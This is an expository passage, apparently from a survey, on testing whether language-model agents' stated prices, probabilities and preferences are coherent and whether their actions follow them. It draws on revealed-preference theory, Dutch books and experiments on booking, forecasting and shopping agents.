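An agent that divides money among risky assets can satisfy GARP without maximising expected utility. Suppose it buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When both tickets cost $1 and it has $5 to spend, it buys 3 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. When rain tickets cost $2, dry tickets still cost $1 and it has $21 to spend, it buys 10 rain tickets and 1 dry one.

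These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't have afforded the second bundle in the first round. But when its budget grew and the price of rain tickets rose, the agent bought more rain tickets and fewer dry ones. No fixed belief about the chance of rain can explain this if each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the last.

The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition in 2015. The tester lists pairs of payoffs from the agent's purchases, each pair containing a larger and a smaller payoff. Each state of the world, such as rain, must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, and so must each round. The tester then divides the price of the larger payoff by the price of the smaller one in each pair and multiplies the results. The product must be no more than 1 for every such list.

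The balancing removes the effects of the agent's beliefs and its budget in each round. The remaining requirement is that the agent buys its larger payoffs where money is cheaper. In the example, the two pairs are 10 and 3 rain tickets, and 2 and 1 dry tickets. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, so the product is 2 and the agent fails. Any agent that passes acts as if it had one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money.

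According to Andrews, no one seems to have applied this test to a language model's choices. Failing it wouldn't always be a fault, because the condition rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, a homeowner may value a dollar more after a fire than before one, and a cautious investor may prefer known odds to unknown ones.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely an agent follows expected utility instead of giving it a pass or a fail. The method assumes that the agent chooses among options with probabilities given by a softmax of their expected utilities, each multiplied by a sensitivity α, which works like the inverse of the temperature in token sampling. An agent with an α of zero chooses at random, and a higher α means it more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner estimates α together with the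 agent's beliefs and utilities.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, having them choose insurance claims to investigate and gambles on urns whose contents were partly unknown. In the urn gambles, GPT-4o's α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 84 at 1 and 52 at 1.5. With these values, GPT-4o would pick the better of two gambles that differ by 0.03 in expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, 96% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 83% at 1.5. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had found that temperatures between 0 and 1 did not affect the CCEI, so α and the CCEI may reflect different kinds of error.

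Claude showed no clear trend, but the insurance experiment was too small to detect even a decline as steep as GPT-4o's. Helzner also warns against using α to rank models by rationality. An agent that avoids unknown odds can still get a high α, because the method can attribute its choices to pessimistic beliefs.

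## Prices and probabilities that contradict one another

Suppose an agent booking a hotel room prefers a sea view to a garden view, and a garden view to a view of the car park. The ranking has no cycle, so the agent passes a transitivity test. But the rooms have different prices, so the agent also has to put a value on each view. If it values the sea view at $50 a night more than the garden view, the garden view at $30 more than the car park, and the sea view at $40 more than the car park, its valuations are inconsistent, because the first two figures imply that the last should be $80.

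The agent ranks the rooms consistently, but no single set of dollar values fits all three figures. If the garden view costs $25 more than the car park view and the sea view costs $35 more than the garden view, the agent will accept both upgrades. But it will refuse to upgrade directly from the car park view to the sea view for the same total of $60. Its preferences at these prices form a cycle, which a test that offered every room at the same price would not have revealed.

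### Two ways to ask what something is worth

In some experimental systems, a language model reads a description of a person's tastes and estimates what the person would pay for each option, and other software then uses these estimates to choose. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another.

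The study used two kinds of question. An item question described something without a price and asked for the most the person would pay for it. A comparison question gave two offers, each with a price, and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second offer is better and could cost more.

Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. If the first offer is item x at price p and the second is item y at price q, the answer to the comparison question should be

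price change = (U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p)

where U is the value of an item in dollars. They allow each item to have any value at all, so a failure can't be the fault of a poor formula for how people value legroom or floor space.

In an invented example, a traveller can take flight X, which lasts 5 hours and costs $300, or flight Y, which lasts 8 hours and costs $220. The model's answers to the item questions are $400 for X and $350 for Y. By these answers, X is worth $100 more than it costs and Y is worth $130 more, so Y is the better offer by $30. But the model's answer to the comparison question is that Y's price would have to fall by $40 to match X, which makes X the better offer by $40.

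The two methods disagree by $70, and the agent's booking depends on which question its developer chose. Booking X costs the traveller $30 in lost value if the item answers are right, and booking Y costs $40 if the comparison is right. An agent that switched between the methods could also pay up to $30 to change from X to Y and up to $40 to change back.

A transitivity test on the item answers could never reveal this problem, because any set of prices forms a ranking.

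To measure the misfit, Ford and colleagues find the dollar values that come closest to all of a model's answers, then calculate how far the answers typically are from those values, using the root mean square error. The misfit can be much smaller than the contradiction between the two methods. In the invented example, the methods contradict each other by $70, but the best values are about $423 for X and $327 for Y, which leaves each of the three answers off by about $23, so the misfit is also about $23.

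### How badly the prices fitted

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels. The questions used nine short descriptions of a person's priorities, such as keeping the fare low or having more space. Each model answered every question 15 times, each in a new conversation.

The table shows the average misfit as a percentage of the offers' average price. The last column shows how often answers to the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers, out of 48 comparisons per model. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only if random variation was unlikely to explain either answer.

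| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 2.1% |

The misfit for hotels was between $104 and $247 a night. Part of the difference from flights and apartments comes from the design. For each description, the hotel questions covered only three rooms, so three values had to explain 23 answers, while the flight questions had 19 values to explain 38 answers. Having more values per answer can fit contradictory answers more closely. But if the contradictions were random and equally large in both cases, this would make the hotel misfit only about a third larger than the flight misfit, and it was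 several times larger.

Hotels nevertheless produced only one of the 19 reversals across all six models, compared with 12 for flights, probably because the hotel offers differed widely in rating and price. The rooms had ratings of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and prices of $100, $550 or $1,000, and an error of $100 rarely changes the choice between such offers. An agent that compares similar hotels at similar prices could make the wrong choice much more often.

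For five of the models, statistical tests ruled out a single set of values for each of the nine descriptions. For Qwen, they did so for only four, but this doesn't make Qwen more consistent, because its misfits were no smaller than those of other models. Its answers must have varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real contradiction harder to tell from noise.

Ford and colleagues also compared direct answers with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer, as with the garden-view room. The two clearly disagreed in 6% of comparisons for Qwen and up to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, but reversals were rare. In a small extra experiment, they divided the change from one offer to another into more steps. GPT-OSS 120B's average discrepancy grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16. An agent that agrees to a series of small upgrades could therefore end up with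 a package it would have refused as a single offer.

### Stated prices and human choices

Ford and colleagues had no human baseline, so their results can't show whether a model's prices are less consistent than those of the person it stands in for. People's prices do contradict their choices in some settings. Since 1971, psychologists have offered people two bets, a small chance of a large prize and a large chance of a modest one. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, while few do the opposite.

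The way people state their preferences seems to cause most of this pattern. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had people choose repeatedly between bets and sure amounts of money. Their choices mostly satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and the prices that Loomes and Pogrebna inferred from those choices produced few reversals, most of them small. When the same people named prices directly, strong reversals returned. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price, and to the chance of winning when they choose.

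A developer could infer an agent's prices from many choices instead of asking for them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* did this for hotel rooms and found that larger models mostly valued desirable features positively and price negatively. But the values differed widely between models, and the models consistently gave some features less weight than a human reference did.

### De Finetti's theorem

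The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, but an agent that ranks outcomes perfectly may still have to estimate them. Suppose a client has booked a $1,000 trip and can insure it against cancellation for $80. When asked how likely the trip is to be cancelled, the agent says 10%, so the policy is worth $100 on average and the agent buys it. When asked in another conversation how likely the trip is to go ahead, the agent says 95%, which implies a 5% chance of cancellation, so the policy is worth only $50 and the agent declines it. Whether the client is insured therefore depends on how the question was worded, even though no one has exploited the agent.

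A set of stated probabilities is coherent, or free of contradiction, if one probability distribution could produce all of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that this is true if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets at those probabilities that guarantees a loss to whoever stated them.

If all the probabilities come from one distribution, every bet at those odds has an average profit of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of the bets, which means no combination can make money in every outcome. Conversely, if no distribution fits the probabilities, some combination of bets makes money in every outcome, though this is harder to prove. A computer can find the most profitable combination by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

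A Dutch book, like a money pump, costs an agent money only if someone uses it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet. An agent has less protection if it must publish prices and trade at them in either direction, as market makers do.

Chadwick and colleagues had already built Dutch books against language models, and Andrews and Sarkar turned the idea into a measure of how incoherent a model is. They calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked:

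guaranteed profit = max over b of [min over outcomes of Σᵢ bᵢ(eᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. The inner minimum finds the worst outcome for the bettor, and the maximum finds the stakes that make this worst outcome as good as possible.

One example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that this number would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. The probability that it would be between −1 and 1 should be the sum of these, 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167.

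A bettor could buy a $100 ticket on each of the narrow ranges for $40.00 and $38.33, and sell the model a $100 ticket on the wide range for $81.67. If the return lands in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays $100, which covers what the bettor owes. If it lands outside, none of the tickets pays. Either way, the bettor keeps $3.34, or about 1.1% of the $300 staked.

The same figure measures how far the model's probabilities are from coherence. To remove the contradiction, at least one of the three probabilities has to change by 1.1 percentage points or more.

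### Fifteen models and 100 forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 cases. They gave the models each stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, built by combining four ranges of the next day's return. They asked each question in a separate conversation, as different users would.

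GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. Someone betting against its forecasts could guarantee an average profit of 0.2% of the stake. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 19.9%. On average, any coherent forecast would have differed from Mistral's by about 20 percentage points on at least one event. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 1% in six of the 100 cases. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.005%.

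These profits measure incoherence. Nobody could have earned them, because nobody could trade at the models' probabilities. They also do not show that an agent would act on the probabilities it states.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scores, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, which is unsurprising because a stock's next daily return is so hard to predict. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

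This correlation between coherence and accuracy follows partly from how the Brier score is calculated, because for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower (better) score whatever happens. Some of the models may also have learned about events in late 2025 during training, and a model that had learned the outcomes would look both coherent and accurate.

Coherence has a practical advantage over accuracy because a tester can check it without waiting for the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, and the guaranteed profit rose to between 0.7% and 0.8%. A lender could run the same kind of check on long-term default forecasts years before the loans mature.

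### Headlines, coffee and phone batteries

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study how the prompt affects coherence. Naming the company increased the guaranteed profit slightly, and adding a recent headline about the company increased it a lot. A headline can be useful evidence, but a model that reads it in 14 separate conversations may interpret it differently each time.

Arithmetic may have caused a similar problem. The forecasts became more coherent when the prompt included the number of past returns in each range, but much less coherent when the model had to count the returns itself and start from the resulting proportions. Perhaps the model counted differently from one conversation to the next.

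The researchers also tested irrelevant remarks by adding one of seven notes from the user, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic, and when the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

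An irrelevant number could make a model's probabilities contradict one another. Suppose a model would normally give an event a 30% chance and its opposite 70%, but the number in a user's remark pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The event now gets 34% while its opposite stays at 70%, so they add up to 104%. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 2% of the stake, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

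Asking the same question five times and averaging the answers reduced the contradictions only modestly, because most of them were stable rather than random. The answers were identical in every run 95% of the time.

Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar effect with questions about politics, economics and other public events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the three models it tested gave exploitable probabilities in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Asking them in a single chat reduced the share to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

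This remedy requires a developer to know which questions are related. An agent that prices loans as applicants arrive can't put next month's applications in today's prompt. The number of related questions can also grow quickly. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would do on the same day, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 percentage points, more than the average for GPT-OSS-120B in the main experiment. An agent that manages a portfolio has to judge many such combinations, because its client's risk depends on which holdings fall together.

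Ford and colleagues also asked every question in a separate conversation. Asking for all the prices at once might reduce the contradictions they found, but they didn't test this.

### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Removing contradictions therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts, and it can make them worse.

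*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to show how correcting contradictory forecasts can make one of them less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The closest coherent forecast is 45% for both. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first figure was already right, and the correction makes it less accurate. The combined squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second figure improves. A client whose decision depended only on the first figure would be worse off.

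Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing contradictions from forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Having a language model with no special training reconcile related forecasts removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set also removed every contradiction and improved the score by 2.8%.

In the most accurate method, Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. Some contradictions remained, but inconsistency fell by 82% to 90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. The reasoning seems to have helped because it contained evidence about which of two conflicting forecasts to trust, which the probabilities alone can't provide.

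## Whether preferences survive new wording and real tasks

A firm that questions an agent about risk or prices wants to predict how the agent will invest or shop. The prediction can fail even if all the answers fit one ranking, because rewording the questions may change the answers, or the agent's work may depend on something the questions didn't measure.

### The same money as a gain and as a loss

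The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of questions in 1979. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second.

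An investment agent with this habit might sell a share if its software shows the gain since January, but hold the same share if it shows the loss since June.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on this problem and 15 others. Six of the problems were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a model ignores how common something is when estimating a probability. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The paper counted an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility and the laws of probability, and as human-like if it made the usual human mistake.

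On the preference problems, the more advanced models made more human-like mistakes. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six problems, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief problems, the more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four model families, newer models were significantly more human-like on preferences than older ones. Larger models were significantly less rational on preferences than smaller ones, but not significantly more human-like.

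Bini and colleagues conjecture that training models on human ratings of their answers may teach them human tastes, and that more data and computing power help with questions that have a right answer.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task, in which models looked at 1,000 charts of share prices and decided how much to invest in each share. The larger models' investments depended more on the eye-catching parts of the chart, as people's investments do.

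These habits were hard to correct. One sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure to calculate expected utility didn't help on the three problems where Bini and colleagues tried it. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid those mistakes cut rational answers by about 29 points. Developers who add a warning to an agent's prompt should therefore check that it doesn't produce the behaviour it describes.

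All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how strongly current models react to such wording.

### What moves a shopping agent

Shopping agents face the trade-offs that questionnaires try to measure, but on web pages full of other information. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents built on 17 models shop in a simulated online store. Each agent opened the pages of two similar products and put the one it judged better in the cart. Over more than 80,000 trials, the researchers changed what the pages displayed, sometimes adding a line of text to nudge the agent, such as "This product is a best seller!"

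The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. In the last two columns, the researchers removed differences in ratings, or in both ratings and prices.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 75.1 | 55.8 |
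| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 53.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 83.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 93.2 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | – |

The human figures come from 30 participants who made 50 choices each, and only the effect of nudges was statistically significant. Even so, most of the agents reacted to ratings and prices far more strongly than the participants did.

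A strong reaction can be coherent. An agent that always takes the higher-rated product, and looks at the price only when ratings are equal, has a complete and transitive ranking. That ranking violates continuity, though, because no saving could make up for a slightly lower rating. Such a rule would explain why GPT-5's preference for the cheaper product was three times as strong when the ratings were equal.

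A small change to the rule makes the resulting choices cyclic. Suppose an agent picks the cheaper product when ratings differ by 5 points or less, and the higher-rated one otherwise. Kettle A has a 90% rating and costs $30, B has 86% and costs $25, and C has 82% and costs $20. The agent picks B over A and C over B because they are cheaper, but it picks A over C because their ratings differ by 8 points. Cherep and colleagues didn't test for cycles, so their results can't show which version of the rule better describes the agents' choices.

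The agents' choices also depended more on which product was cheaper than on how much cheaper it was. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the effect was modest. A client would normally want an agent to give more weight to a $200 saving than to a $2 one.

The nudges are harder to judge. The most effective one presented the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, which would be useful information if it were true. The second most effective offered two for the price of one, which is worth money. An agent also has little else to go on when ratings and prices are equal, so the middle column of the table is a better guide to how far a seller could steer it in practice. In that column, a line of text added 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost nothing for Llama 4 Maverick.

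In another experiment, a single sentence about the customer changed these effects almost completely. Agents told that the customer was on a tight budget chose mainly by price, and agents told that the customer distrusted experts mostly ignored the nudges. Cherep and colleagues compare these sentences to switches, because the agents gave up almost everything else to satisfy the stated preference. A firm that measured an agent's trade-offs without describing the customer would therefore learn little about how the agent chooses when it has a description.

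### Preferences that didn't work as incentives

A preference could also stay the same under every wording and still have no influence on an agent's work. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or another, and fitted utilities to the choices with the method Mazeika and colleagues had used. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so by the usual standard these preferences were highly coherent.

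Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

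Excluding ties, the judges picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The size of the gap between the two utilities made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one produced the better entry 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the entry to one written for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. The models could therefore vary the quality of their writing, and the judges could detect the difference.

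These comparisons don't show that the models took the prize seriously. An exhortation is a direct instruction, whereas a prize is only a reason to act, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The harmful causes did have an effect, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

The test also measured effort, whereas an economic agent expresses its preferences mainly through its choices. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. If that holds for other decisions, a lender has little reason to fear that an agent will write a sloppier memo about a borrower from a country it ranks low, and more reason to check what the agent recommends.

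### Bets that disagree with stated beliefs

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose an agent says an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a ticket that pays $100 if it happens costs $45. If the agent wants to make money, it should buy the ticket. If it bets against the event instead, nobody could have predicted its action from its stated belief and goal.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on seven models with questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model gave its own probability, was told the market's, and then placed a bet. The bets went in the direction of the stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their beliefs in a majority of cases. Most of the models bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they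 could turn a probability into a bet.

The prompt may have caused some of the mismatch. It told the models that the market was fair, which is a good reason to adopt the market's probability. An agent that did so would expect no profit from either side of the bet and could pick one arbitrarily. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, because the models mostly bet in the same direction when the researchers gave them a different goal. A fixed habit, such as betting on the favourite, could explain both the mismatch and this consistency.

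Pal and colleagues also tested whether models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event D after new evidence E:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not D) × (1 − P(D))]

Suppose a lending agent estimates that an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, then learns that the applicant has missed a payment. If the agent also estimates that 40% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers miss a payment, its new estimate should be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 31%. If its new estimate is 55%, that is about 24 percentage points too high.

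In an experiment with diabetes records, the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a typical error of 24 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by about 50. Every model except GPT-4o also gave less accurate estimates after it received more of the patient's measurements.

These errors probably overstate the problem. The researchers allowed the models to answer only T or F and treated the probability of the token T as the model's belief, but a model that thinks diabetes is 60% likely could answer T every time. More evidence could make the answer more decisive without making the model's estimate more extreme.

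### Testing beliefs against actions without a utility function

A tester normally has to know what an agent wants to say that its action contradicts its belief. An agent that estimates a 5% chance of default and rejects the loan might doubt its estimate, or it might strongly dislike defaults. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test that works whatever the agent wants, provided that its utility depends only on its action and the true outcome.

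The first condition is that the stated belief must include all the agent's information about the outcome. Suppose a lending agent assigns each of 200 applicants a 20% chance of default, but approves 100 and rejects 100. If 10% of the approved group would default and 30% of the rejected group would, the agent's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities left out.

The second condition is that actions must follow beliefs. As the stated probability of an event rises, the agent has to shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the event happens. For each action a, let d(a) be its utility if the event happens minus its utility if it doesn't, and let q(a, p) be how often the agent takes the action when it states the probability p. The condition is that

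Σ q(a, p) × d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) × d(a) whenever p < p′

where the sums run over all the actions. The tester doesn't need to know the utilities, because a computer can search for values of d that satisfy the condition. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests if and only if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. A deceptive agent could still pass.

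They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and diagnoses in four medical tasks, using separate conversations for the two. They ran GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning, which made 16 combinations of model and task. All 16 failed the first test, though mostly by a small amount. Knowing the model's diagnosis as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15% for Llama, but only 5% to 6% for the others. Only one combination, Llama on feverish children, clearly failed the second test.

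Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another, as in a Dutch book test. Models that did well at matching actions to beliefs didn't necessarily do well on this check. A lender that has removed the contradictions from an agent's default forecasts would still have to check that the agent's decisions follow those forecasts.

Newer models answer more consistently when the wording changes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's belief, could predict the model's answers to prompts not used to calculate it. For the most capable models, this number correctly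 ordered 80% to 95% of the compared answers, where guessing would get 50%.

Some prompts described the same decision in three ways. In the first, the model was to act if the event was at least 33% likely. In the second, missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. A risk-neutral agent would act in the same cases under all three. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, treated the three versions almost alike.

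This is the best evidence that new wording matters less for current models, and it conflicts with the impression given by the older models that Pal and colleagues tested. However, the prompts told the models how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Following those instructions consistently doesn't show that the models have a consistent trade-off of their own, which an agent relies on when its principal leaves the choice open.

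### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

One explanation for these failures is that the models have no stable preferences and answer each question according to its wording. This explanation fits weak and older models best. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question again, if it is one they should have a clear answer to. Models fine-tuned on narrow material often did contradict themselves, so a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own business can't assume that the original's test results still apply. Even a model that answers a repeated question consistently may answer differently when the wording changes.

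Another possibility is that the questionnaire measures something stable that doesn't guide the agent's work. A model might name the outcome a thoughtful person would be expected to prefer, much as people do in surveys. Zhou and Ackerman favour this kind of reading and conclude that the usual method doesn't find desires that motivate a model. The match between preferences and donation advice counts against this reading, at least for tasks in which the agent gives advice.

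The preference may also be real but have no bearing on the task. For example, a model may prefer one charity to another without treating that as a reason to write a better essay. A stronger consideration may also hide the preference. GPT-5's preference for low prices looked moderate until Cherep and colleagues made the ratings equal, and then it decided most purchases.

An experiment with an AI travel agent could separate the three. A tester would first ask, in several wordings, how much the agent would pay to shorten a flight by an hour, then calculate the same value from the flights it books on a realistic website. If the agent answers $5 to one wording and $90 to another, it has no stable value for an hour. If it answers about $40 to every wording but its bookings consistently imply $10, the questionnaire is measuring something other than the value that guides its bookings.

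If flight time has no effect on the bookings, the tester could display it next to the price and remove differences in airline ratings. If the bookings then imply a value of about $40 an hour again, that would mean the agent had the preference but didn't apply it on the original page. The tester would also need a control that tells the agent in the prompt that the traveller values an hour at $40. If that doesn't change the bookings either, the agent may be failing to read the page, and the tester can't infer anything about its preferences from the experiment.

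## Giving an agent the preferences of the person it acts for

A perfectly coherent agent can still make the wrong trade-off for its client. If an agent booking flights consistently values saving an hour of flight time at $40, but its client is a student who values it at $10, the agent will pay $30 extra for a flight that is an hour shorter, which is $20 more than the hour is worth to the student.

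The client could describe the right trade-off in words or show the agent some past choices. A developer could also train the preference into the model.

### Written instructions and past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the first two methods in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received the instructions, and another received the 13 choices. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The agents' choices could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

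| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Agents given a person's past choices scored three percentage points higher than agents given instructions, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. The difference is statistically clear, and it looks larger given that an agent got 65% right without knowing anything about the person. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder questions. Easy questions reveal less about a person because most people answer them the same way.

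The instructions seem to have done worse because of what people wrote, since Claude's descriptions of the same 13 choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions were over six times as long as people's instructions and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people more often wrote "highest" and "chance". But instructions by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own, so the result depends on which model does the writing.

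People whose choices violated expected utility were the hardest to predict from instructions. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the $30 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second. To describe this pattern, a person would have to explain how they feel about certainty as well as how much risk they accept. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns in each person's choices. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from past choices by 2.6. Among people who showed none, the two methods were about equally accurate.

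The design favoured past choices in that the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. An instruction such as "never risk the rent money" can apply to decisions that look nothing like a lottery, and 13 lottery choices could not reveal it.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent predicted a person better than the other, the person picked the better one 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An agent given both kinds of information has to resolve conflicts between them, which arose in about a quarter of cases. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%, so a client who changed providers could get different decisions from the same information.

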